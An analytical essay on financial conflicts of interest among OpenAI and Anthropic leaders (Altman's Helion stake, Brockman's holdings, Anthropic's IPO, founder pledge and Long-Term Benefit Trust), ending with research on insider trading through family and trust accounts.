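Altman helped to found Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up, and sits on its board. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. A spokesperson for Altman said that he owns no equity in Merge Labs. A disclosure form that covered only shareholdings would therefore omit it, but a board seat would be enough to create a conflict under the criminal statute for US officials.

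### Helion

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to build the first nuclear fusion power plant. Altman invested early, in 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ), and became chairman of its board in 2015. In 2021 he contributed $375 million to a $500 million funding round. According to GeekWire, he confirmed on the witness stand that he owned about one-third of the company by late 2025. No company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power. Helion initially said its latest machine was on track to produce a net surplus of electricity in 2024, but it missed that date. It has since said that the machine met technical milestones that strengthened its confidence.

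Altman first brought Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022. He testified that he asked the directors to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, one of the directors, was uneasy. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she testified that OpenAI was considering a large energy supply agreement although Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. Altman and Brockman both had stakes in Helion (California Insider, 2026). Zilis has children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness, but Altman's own testimony confirms that he proposed working with Helion.

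OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman described it as a chance to buy power later, and OpenAI has never received electricity from Helion. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

Altman then helped Helion raise money outside OpenAI. He joined its January 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $5.4 billion, and asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to take part. SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI at the time. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, and some of his staff were surprised not to have been involved. No recusal inside OpenAI would have covered Altman's request, because the decision belonged to SoftBank. SoftBank was dealing with Altman on both transactions and so had a reason to keep him happy, though it may simply have liked the investment.

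For Helion's next round, which investors expected to reach $1 billion, Altman proposed that OpenAI put in about $500 million. The price would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times the earlier figure. If Altman owned exactly one-third and the small effect of issuing new shares is ignored, his stake would have risen on paper from

⅓ × $5.4 billion = $1.8 billion

to

⅓ × $35 billion ≈ $11.7 billion.

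He would have gained almost $10 billion on paper from a round in which OpenAI supplied half a billion dollars. He could not easily have sold at that price, and a high valuation for a company without revenue can disappear quickly. Even so, the gain would have been more than the total value of his stakes in the nine companies at the end of 2025.

Some of the OpenAI employees who heard about the plan were unnerved and saw no immediate benefit to OpenAI. Those who examined the request doubted that the technology would work. According to people familiar with the discussions, some avoided a Slack channel about the investment for fear that their messages might end up in court. The conflict made it harder for staff to discuss the chief executive's proposal frankly in writing, even though their doubts seem to have reached the people who decided.

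OpenAI refused to invest, but in March 2026 it signed a second agreement with Helion. This is probably the contract that *The Wall Street Journal* described in April, which gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Altman testified that he knew of the March agreement but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, and wrote on X that it was difficult to be on both boards as the companies began to explore working together "at significant scale".

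The contract could raise the value of Altman's stake even if OpenAI invested nothing. People familiar with the matter said that Helion cited the contract in talks with investors. After OpenAI refused, Helion cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, with Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, due to lead the round. At that valuation, a one-third stake would be worth $5 billion, almost three times the value of Altman's stake at the old price. Wallstreetcn reports that Thrive invested in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion and that Altman's stake was then worth at least $4.1 billion.

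Altman said in court that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". On that description, he could still suggest Helion as a partner, recommend it to the directors, and propose an investment for others to accept or reject. He acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing, and he had been doing this work while he chaired Helion's board. Recusal from the final decisions still has some value, and the best evidence for this is OpenAI's refusal of the $500 million. But the employees who assessed the proposal knew who had made it and how much he could gain.

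### Brockman's two interests

Brockman's stake in OpenAI is much larger than any of Altman's outside holdings. He agreed in court on 4 May 2026 that it was worth almost $30 billion, a figure not previously public. That was about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) calls him one of the company's largest individual shareholders. He testified that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026).

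Musk's lawyers argued that Brockman had wanted to become rich from the start, citing a 2017 journal entry in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is evidence that he thought about money the year the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company. But it doesn't show that he chose that structure to get rich, since OpenAI also needed far more money for computing than its donors were giving.

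In the same year, Altman gave Brockman a percentage of his family office. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the value of that share at $10 million at the time. The report does not name the family office, so it is unclear whether this was Hydrazine. Altman mentioned the arrangement to Jared Birchall, head of Musk's family office, who told Musk in an email that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side". Birchall thought Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Brockman testified that he had not discussed his pay directly with Musk. When a lawyer pressed him on whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

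The gift could affect Brockman's independence in two ways. A person who has received $10 million from a colleague may feel grateful and find it harder to oppose that colleague or vote to remove him. Brockman would also share in the profits if a deal with OpenAI raised the value of a company held by the family office. He would then have a financial reason to approve the same deals as Altman, even though a colleague's approval is supposed to be a check on those deals.

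The gift to Brockman may have had an innocent purpose, as one of several ways to reward people who could have earned much more elsewhere. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017 and could not pay its staff in shares. Altman testified that he had donated $3.75 million to it at the start and later gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that". An innocent purpose would not remove the conflict, and if other employees received similar gifts, the question about independence would apply to them as well.

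The money probably matters less now than it did in 2017. Ten million dollars is about 1/3,000 of $30 billion, so even if Brockman's share of the family office has grown many times over, he has far more to gain from OpenAI's success than from Altman's investments. Gratitude and a long working relationship may outlast the financial motive, but disclosure forms don't cover them.

Brockman also testified that he owned shares in Cerebras at times when OpenAI was discussing buying it. OpenAI did not buy the company but agreed in 2026 to spend heavily on its chips. Brockman also has a stake in Helion, so if Altman withdrew from a decision about Helion and left it to Brockman, another Helion shareholder would be making it. The press accounts of the testimony do not establish what part Brockman played in OpenAI's decisions on either company, or whether he recused himself.

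### The case for Altman and the board

OpenAI's defence is that the board knew about Altman's interests and that other people made the final decisions. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times. Taylor is well placed to know what Altman has told the board, but he is also responsible for the board's supervision and so has a reason to defend it. He speaks for the directors who took over after the crisis, not for those who had complained.

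Molo argued that Altman had an "obvious conflict" when he led negotiations over the $200 million Reddit content deal. According to GeekWire, Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action. He said he took part at the board's request because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room with him, and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

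If this account is right, Altman disclosed the conflict and the board decided to use him anyway. Boards may do that when nobody else has the necessary knowledge. But "recusal" is an odd word for what he did, since he took part in the negotiation and withdrew only from approving the result. The directors could reject the terms he brought them, though they would have had difficulty knowing whether a negotiator without Reddit shares would have paid less.

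Helion's spokesperson also said that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI, and that he left the Helion board so the companies could explore future partnerships. The defence is consistent on this point, and no court or regulator has found that Altman broke OpenAI's policy. But OpenAI has published neither the policy nor any findings of the audit committee, so the public has to take the testimony of the chief executive and the chair largely on trust.

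### Congress, the states and the verdict

*The Wall Street Journal* published its account of the Helion and Stoke proposals in April 2026. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether organisations had used nonprofit money to inflate the value of companies in which their executives held interests. In the letter, the committee's chairman, James Comer, requested a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts. He also requested all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and all of OpenAI's past and present conflict of interest policies for directors and officers. The deadline was 22 May.

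Comer took his facts from press reports, which he cited, so his letter does not independently confirm them. The old policies he requested would help establish what Altman had to declare in 2023, when the directors complained. It is unclear whether OpenAI provided the briefing or the documents.

Ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission four days after Comer. Montana's Austin Knudsen led the group, which also included the attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They alleged that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing documents with particular care. They also asked for more information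 about his 2023 dismissal and any arrangements for controlling his conflicts.

State pension funds were a large part of their argument. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains that these funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the company was listed and index funds had to include it. The SEC declined to comment.

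All ten attorneys general are Republicans, as is Comer, who supported Musk's work for the federal government in 2025. Musk's critics say that he and other competitors are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But Altman is also an ally of President Trump, so party loyalty doesn't fully explain the letters. The politics also don't affect whether Altman owned a third of Helion when he proposed that OpenAI invest in it.

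The trial ended without a ruling on any of this. Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk sued in 2024, and the jurors found that any harm to him came before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022.

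OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the result procedural and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. xAI's appeal in that court concerns trade secrets (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), not Altman's investments. The verdict did not settle the allegation of self-dealing against Altman. The Reddit negotiation and the Helion agreements all came years after the cut-off dates.

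Two other inquiries could easily be confused with these, but neither is about the executives' investments. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, announces a consumer protection investigation of the hacking that took place during OpenAI's tests that summer. AP reports that several states have also subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users.

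### The listing documents

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that regulators can read such a draft before the public does. Until OpenAI files publicly, investors cannot read its account of its dealings with related persons. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

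Related parties received 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to leaked figures that Wallstreetcn relayed from a report in *The Information*. Much of that money paid for computing from large investors such as Microsoft, so the figure does not measure how much went to Altman's companies.

Investors may also learn less from the public version than they expect. The related-person rule would probably require OpenAI to describe its Helion agreements, since Altman's one-third stake is far above the rule's 10% exclusion. But the listing documents might omit the $3.2 million holding in Cerebras, which the court exhibit mentioned, because it is almost certainly a tiny fraction of a company with a $10 billion contract.

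### Commercial deals and safety decisions

The documented conflicts all concern commercial decisions about whether to buy power from Helion, chips from Cerebras or content from Reddit, and whether to invest in Helion or Stoke. No testimony or press report cited here shows that Altman's or Brockman's outside investments influenced a decision to train, release, restrict or pause a model. Zilis complained that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without first telling the board, but this allegation concerned candour and oversight, and she did not link it to anyone's investments.

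The energy and computing deals are the most closely connected to safety decisions, because a long pause in training would reduce OpenAI's need for energy and computing. Helion's connection is still weak, since it has no electricity to sell and a delay of a few weeks to one model would hardly affect a contract that runs to 2035. But a decision to stop building larger models for several years might well affect the contract. If Altman had to make that decision, his Helion stake would be relevant even though the decision was not about Helion.

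Altman also has no direct equity in OpenAI. The attorneys general objected that his interests "have only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". That is a defect for a shareholder, but it may be an advantage for someone who wants him to be willing to delay a dangerous model, because he has less to lose than most chief executives if OpenAI's value falls. He told *Vanity Fair* that if the share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). When he postponed the listing, he cited the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Such statements are easy to make before a company has a listed share price. At a conference in late 2026, Altman said that he should have taken equity, as Brockman had advised him to, and he had earlier called his refusal a "big trust-destroying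 thing" (NDTV Profit, *$30 Billion Mistake?*).

Brockman has much more at stake in a release decision. A 3% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $900 million on paper, but a disclosure form limited to outside investments would not list his OpenAI shares.

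## Anthropic: relatives on the staff, charitable shares and voting rights

Anthropic had to disclose its leaders' holdings of its own shares before it could list on Nasdaq, so outsiders know far more about those holdings than about any investments its leaders have elsewhere. Its October registration statement listed the founders' shares but gave no price, so readers could not work out their value. Anthropic amended the statement on 2 November 2026 and filled in most of the blanks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The eventual price was $83, above Anthropic's target range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

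NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares in the offering. According to Financial Express, each co-founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares. Seven sales of that size add up to exactly the reported total, so the seven founders were evidently the only existing shareholders who sold. Each received about $280 million before costs.

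### The Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also chairs its board, so she leads the body that supervises her brother Dario, the chief executive. In 2025 he earned $17.96 million and she earned $16.41 million, according to Financial Express. Their salaries and their stock and option awards were the same, and almost all of the difference came from the cost of his security and private flights.

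Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of the technical staff, to help craft its safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the appointment and, as a private company, had no duty to do so. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it the following month, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed it. Their article presented the appointment as another family connection at a company that a brother and sister already led. Karnofsky was also well qualified for the job, since he had co-founded Open Philanthropy and written about the risks of AI for years.

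After the offering, Daniela Amodei's holding, which includes Karnofsky's options and stock units, came to 238,030,562 shares, worth $19.8 billion at $83 each. If the share price fell 5%, the couple would lose about $988 million on paper. If Karnofsky had to complete an individual declaration, it would cover his own options and stock units but omit his wife's shares. The invented safety lead whose spouse owned $10 million of shares was in the same position, though that holding was about 2,000 times smaller.

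Karnofsky's own holding is hard to work out from the combined total. His wife's total is about 771,000 shares higher than her brother's own holding, a difference worth $64 million. But the founders' holdings differ by up to 3.5 million shares, so this gap is weak evidence of how much he owns.

Disclosure would achieve little here, because everyone at Anthropic presumably knows that Karnofsky is married to the president and is the chief executive's brother-in-law. The harder problem is that a junior researcher who thinks Karnofsky's safety plan is too weak might hesitate to tell him so, even if none of the three owned any shares.

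Anthropic's listing brings one new duty under Item 404, the rule on related persons. The rule counts employment as a transaction, so Anthropic must disclose the pay of a director's close relative if it exceeds $120,000. The rule covers Karnofsky twice, as the husband of one director and the brother-in-law of another. Shareholders can therefore learn his pay, but Anthropic does not have to disclose under this rule which safety decisions he takes part in.

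Nasdaq's rules also allow family influence over the choice of directors. Most listed companies must leave the selection of board candidates to independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because its founders together have more than half of the votes on general matters. Daniela Amodei may therefore lawfully sit on the committee that nominates directors, although those directors will supervise her brother and judge her own work. Her influence from such a seat would be limited because a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

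### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis were public eight years before Anthropic hired him. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he then led, announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei. It also said that Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

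None of these ties was a shareholding, so they would not have appeared on a form about financial interests. Most of the rules for officials and auditors would not have covered a fiancée's brother either. Open Philanthropy's statement let any reader of the grant page see why Karnofsky might favour OpenAI, and critics of the grant could quote it. But Open Philanthropy still made the grant, and disclosing the ties did not make its leader less close to the people who would benefit.

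### Votes without a financial interest

Dario Amodei holds two irrevocable proxies to vote 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds. If the share price fell 5% from $83, the funds would lose about $19 million and Amodei would lose nothing on these shares. The shares therefore count as his under a test based on voting control, but not under one based on financial gain.

These proxies explain why the press has published two different figures for his holding. Mint put it at roughly 240.6 million shares, while Financial Express gave 245,259,100. The difference is the charities' shares:

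240,637,980 + 4,621,120 = 245,259,100.

The chief executive's rank among the founders depends on whether the charities' shares are counted. Mint reported that five co-founders owned more shares than he did, and on the full list all six did. With the charities' shares included, he ranks first. Including them is right for assessing how many shares he can vote, but not for assessing what he can gain.

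The proxies add very little to his power at present. After the offering there were about 7.58 billion Class A shares, the ordinary voting kind, and together they carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The charities' shares therefore carry

4.62 million ÷ 7,583 million × 49.9% ≈ 0.03%

of the votes. Shareholders also vote on matters such as the election of directors and not on whether to release a model.

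The arrangement would matter more if later gifts followed it. If the founders gave away 80% of their shares and every recipient signed a similar proxy, Amodei would vote about 1.34 billion donated shares, or almost 9% of all general votes, with no financial interest in any of them. The existing proxies are irrevocable, so the two charities cannot take their votes back if they come to disagree with how Anthropic handles dangerous models. A charity that plans to sell its shares soon may not mind losing the vote.

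By contrast, Amazon and Alphabet hold non-voting shares, worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They could gain a great deal from a model release but cannot use these shares to vote for directors who might favour one. They have other kinds of influence, since both sell Anthropic computing power.

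### The founders' 80% pledge

All seven co-founders have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which relays *Fortune*, Dario Amodei first announced the pledge in a January 2026 essay arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its registration statement but described it as "voluntary" and "revocable" (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*). The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they may use charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds.

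The table shows how much the founders would lose if the share price fell 5% from $83, based on their holdings after the offering.

| Holding | Shares | Value | Loss from a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, whole holding | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion | $985 million |
| The 80% he has pledged | 189.8 million | $15.8 billion | $788 million |
| The 20% he would keep | 47.5 million | $3.9 billion | $197 million |
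| All seven founders, whole holdings | 1,673 million | $138.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| The 80% they have pledged | 1,339 million | $111.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| The 20% they would keep | 335 million | $27.8 billion | $1.4 billion |

These values are slightly too high because the holdings include options that the founders must pay to exercise and stock units that may not have vested. *Forbes* put Dario Amodei's wealth at $19.8 billion at the offering price, which is close to the figure in the table.

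The value of the pledge depends on the share price, and estimates of it almost doubled in a month although the founders had promised nothing new. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its figure on the last private price. Four weeks later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion, which is 80% of the shares the founders held before selling any, valued at $83 each. After trading began, World Journal estimated it at about $150 billion.

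A founder who has pledged shares still owns all of them until they are transferred, and can vote them, sell them or cancel the pledge. A declaration should therefore list the whole holding, perhaps with a note about the pledge. Listing only the 20% that Amodei intends to keep would understate his current interest by $15.8 billion.

Even a completed gift would leave him with a large interest. A 5% loss on the remaining 20% would be $197 million, about 280 times his $700,000 annual salary at the end of 2025. But a person with $3.9 billion, or even $19.7 billion, would probably not live any differently after losing 5% of it. For someone this rich, the share price may matter more as a measure of success, or as a source of money for causes, than as personal income.

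For that reason the pledge could affect a safety decision in either direction. A founder who sincerely expects to give the money away has less personal reason to protect the share price, and this is the best argument that the pledge reduces the conflict of interest. But the same founder may think that a higher price will pay for more medical research or AI safety work, and a risky release is easier to justify to oneself when the profit is going to a good cause. Nobody can tell from the pledge alone which effect is stronger.

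The founders can also give away nearly all their shares without losing control. They hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company, Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. According to World Journal, a founder can remain a member by keeping just 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing. For Dario Amodei, that would be about 4.7 million shares, worth roughly $394 million. If the founders completed their pledge, their financial interest would therefore fall by four-fifths, but they would still hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

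### Matching employees' gifts

Ordinary employees have a smaller version of the same arrangement. Anthropic matches their donations at up to three to one, according to Canelakes, and Rijo lists donation matching among the material contracts in the filing. If an employee gives away shares worth $100,000 and receives the full match, charities get $400,000. If the full amount is in Anthropic shares and the price falls by 5% before the charities sell, they lose $20,000. The employee's individual declaration would not include the donated shares.

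Shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors. If employees give to nonprofits that evaluate AI models or campaign for stricter rules, those nonprofits will also have more to spend when Anthropic's share price is high. An evaluator that holds donated Anthropic shares would have a clear financial interest in the company it tests, but could remove that interest by selling the shares promptly.

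### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main check on the founders' and investors' interests is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors make a profit. It first became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside those of shareholders. That form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a particular case but gives nobody outside the company the power to replace them if they don't, so Anthropic added the trust to provide that power.

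The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights. Financial Express reports that Anthropic intends to have five trustees. The company wants them to be "financially disinterested" and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It does not pay them in shares. Financial Express reports that the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee. His fee does not rise with sales, although any paid trustee has some reason to want to stay in the post.

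Whether a trustee is disinterested also depends on how broadly the term is defined. A trustee with no Anthropic shares might be married to an Anthropic engineer, own a large stake in a chip supplier or hope to work for Anthropic one day. A strict definition would exclude a trustee in any of these positions, while one that covered only the trustee's own Anthropic shares would not. An individual declaration omits these interests for the same reason.

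A trustee's hope of later working for Anthropic is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. He had to leave because an executive works for the company that the trust oversees and would normally receive shares in it. Anthropic can reasonably argue that someone who understands its mission and has studied it from outside is an excellent recruit. The move does not show that he was less than impartial as a trustee.

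The concern is the period before he left. A trustee who is discussing a job with Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying its managers, and the job could be worth far more than the trustee's fee. Under the criminal statute for US officials, such talks alone would disqualify an official from matters affecting the prospective employer. An Anthropic trustee could hardly step aside in the same way and keep working, because all of the trust's business concerns Anthropic. The safest course is for a trustee to resign before serious talks begin. The remaining trustees may also notice that the company hires from the trust, which could influence even those who have never discussed a job.

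### Disinterested trustees, interested directors

The trustees choose directors, who may own shares. Vas Narasimhan, one of the two members of the safety and risk committee, joined the board in April 2026 after the trust nominated him. He has 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offering price, according to Financial Express. A 5% fall in the share price from that level would reduce their value by about $730,000.

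Almost all of that interest is held through Bodhi LLC, which belongs to Narasimhan and his wife and owns 169,770 of the shares. He alone controls how it invests and votes. Bodhi paid $9,999,614 for the shares, which were worth about $14.1 million at the offering price. He will receive the other 6,280 through restricted stock units. A declaration that covered only interests in his own name would have shown less than 4% of the total, plus perhaps the name of Bodhi. The public knows about the rest because the prospectus had to include it, both in the table of holdings and in the section on related parties. His case is good evidence that a rule requiring disclosure of interests held through companies can work.

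Anthropic will also pay its outside directors mainly in stock. According to Financial Express, a policy adopted in September 2026 gives them $100,000 a year in cash and, starting in 2027, stock awards worth $325,000. Listed companies commonly pay directors in stock so that they will care about shareholders' returns. The stock also gives a director on a safety committee a reason to hope that a delay will prove unnecessary. The trust could ask its directors to hold no shares, but it might then find fewer experienced candidates.

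### Can the founders overrule the trust?

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which relays *The Information*, reports that the founders want so many votes to keep control of the company's direction after outside shareholders arrive. Each founder's shares carry only about 1.6% of the votes, so without special votes, large investors could outvote all seven and demand faster releases. On this argument, founders who care about safety need control to act on that concern.

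Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is less comfortable with the result. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E, another special class of stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the founders. It carries votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights, and Rijo reports that employees lose it if they join a competitor.

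If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the disinterested trustees are the ones with the most money at stake. The founders own shares worth $138.9 billion, and many employees are paid in shares. Neither special class of shares pays its holders anything, but the same people also own ordinary shares that do. The trust still has some protection because the two groups must agree. If the founders tried to weaken the trust over a safety dispute, employees might side with it, though those about to sell their shares might not.

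Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he sees it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its formal powers support his view. The trustees appoint and remove directors but do not manage the company day to day. If they objected to a model release, they could replace the directors who had allowed it, but customers would probably be using the model by then.

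## What other fields show about the use of relatives and entities

Outsiders cannot systematically study how AI company staff hold interests through relatives, companies and trusts, because any staff declarations stay inside the AI companies and securities filings leave out most employees. The cases that have become public are not a fair sample. A newspaper revealed the Altman family's stake in Stoke Space, and a stock market listing revealed Narasimhan's company. Outsiders cannot infer from either case how a biologist on a testing team invests.

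Better evidence exists on other groups: US company insiders, who must report their trades; investors in Finland, where a register records everyone's shares; and people whom the US authorities have accused of insider trading. Most researchers studying these groups looked for well-timed trades. A safety lead's shares raise a different concern, because they could sway a decision even if the lead never trades. But the research still shows how often people with valuable information use accounts in other names, and whose names they choose.

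### Insiders who trade through family accounts and trusts

Directors, officers and large shareholders of listed US companies report trades in their company's shares on the SEC's Form 4. They mark each trade as direct (in their own account) or indirect (in another account linked to them), and can explain whose account it was. Goldie, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Insider Trading*, collected the forms from July 2003 to December 2017 and searched the explanations for words such as "wife", "son", "trust" and "foundation". Indirect trades made up 18.2% of about 1.59 million open-market purchases and sales, and 33.2% of purchases alone.

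The researchers then compared how well the purchases performed. For each month, they built an imaginary portfolio of all the stocks insiders had bought through one type of account. They measured its return over the following month and subtracted the return that four general market factors would predict. The remainder, called the abnormal return, is a rough measure of how much the buyers knew or how well they chose.

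| Account | Share of all trades | Abnormal return on purchases, next month | Difference from own account (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's own | 81.8% | 0.65% | – |
| Any indirect account | 18.2% | 0.89% | 0.25 |
| Any family member's | 8.2% | 1.09% | 0.45 |
| Spouse's | 2.0% | 1.27% | 0.63 |
| Child's | 5.2% | 1.30% | 0.65 |
| Any trust | 8.1% | 1.05% | 0.40 |
| Foundation | 0.3% | 0.75% | 0.10 |

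The rows overlap because a trust for a child counts under both headings. In the month after purchase, $1 million of shares returned $6,500 more than predicted when insiders bought for themselves, and $13,000 more when they bought for a child. The difference for all indirect accounts together is weak evidence, because chance could fairly easily produce one that large. The evidence for a difference in family accounts is much stronger. The foundation result means little because it rests on only 222 purchases.

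Goldie and colleagues point out that concealment cannot explain the pattern, because insiders report direct and indirect trades on the same form under their own names. Tax is a more likely reason. A parent who expects shares to rise can buy them in a child's account, so that the child receives the gain free of gift and estate tax. Insiders also buy shares in their own accounts to gain control of a company, and those purchases need not be well timed.

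Some insiders may still have traded on secret information. Indirect trades predicted earnings surprises better than direct trades did, which general stock-picking skill doesn't easily explain. But the researchers could not see what any insider knew, so they found a correlation but could not establish a motive. They also mention an earlier analysis, covering 1975 to 1996, that found no significant difference between the two kinds of trade.

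For the design of a disclosure form, the number of indirect trades matters more than their returns. A form that covered only insiders' own accounts would have omitted at least the 13.9% of purchases they made in family accounts, and up to 33.2% depending on how it treated trusts and retirement accounts. These purchases are public only because the SEC's rule covers them. If an employer asked staff only about their own accounts, and they traded as these insiders did, they could leave out roughly the same share of their purchases without breaking the rules.

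The study is less informative about companies and funds. Its keywords covered families, trusts, retirement accounts and foundations, and at least 90,000 of the 289,000 indirect trades fit none of these categories. Many presumably went through private companies and partnerships, but the published results do not show whether those trades did better or worse.

### Accounts that belong to young children

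Unlike Form 4, Finland's share register does not depend on insiders to report honestly, because it records each investor's age and daily purchases and sales. *Informed Trading through the Accounts of Children* (Berkman, Koch and Westerholm, 2013) used the register for 1995 to 2010 to compare the accounts of children aged ten or under with those of older investors. The data covered half a million accounts, according to GBH's *To Find Insider Trading, Follow the Kids' Money* (2013).

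The children's accounts did better, by an average of 0.09% on the day after a trade. That is only €9 on a purchase of €10,000. The advantage was far larger just before important news:

| Trades on the day before | Share in the right direction | Average advantage over older investors |
|---|---|---|
| Major earnings announcements | 57% | 1.1% |
| Large price changes | 58% | 2.1% |
| Takeover announcements | 72% | More than 12% |

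Because young children do not pick stocks, Berkman and colleagues looked for the adults who traded through their accounts. They matched children to guardians by surname, or by finding company accounts that made similar trades. These guardians were richer than other adults, and the stocks they bought for themselves also did well. But before takeovers, they did no better than other adults when trading in their own accounts, and outperformed them only when trading through the children's accounts.

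Innocent explanations are possible here too. Parents who open share accounts for small children tend to be wealthy, may be good investors, and may use their best investment ideas in their children's accounts. They also seldom need to sell a child's shares to pay a bill, which is a common reason for badly timed sales. An informed parent might also split a large order between several accounts to avoid moving the price. The remaining explanation is that some guardians had inside information and used a child's name to hide the trade from the authorities.

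The takeover result is the hardest to explain by skill, since companies keep takeovers secret until they announce them. Even so, the register does not record who received a tip. Matching by surname also misses mothers whose surname differs from their child's and can link strangers who share one. The study shows that informed trades were unusually common in children's accounts, but not how many of them broke the law.

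Court cases are better evidence of concealment. Peter Chang was chairman and chief executive of Alliance Fiber Optic Products, and as an insider he had to report his holdings. In an SEC case that Goldie and colleagues describe, he traded secretly through accounts in the names of his wife and brother before two earnings announcements and the company's sale in 2016. The SEC alleged that he posed as his brother when dealing with a brokerage firm, and that the scheme made more than $2 million in profits and avoided losses. Chang pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted trading through the two accounts.

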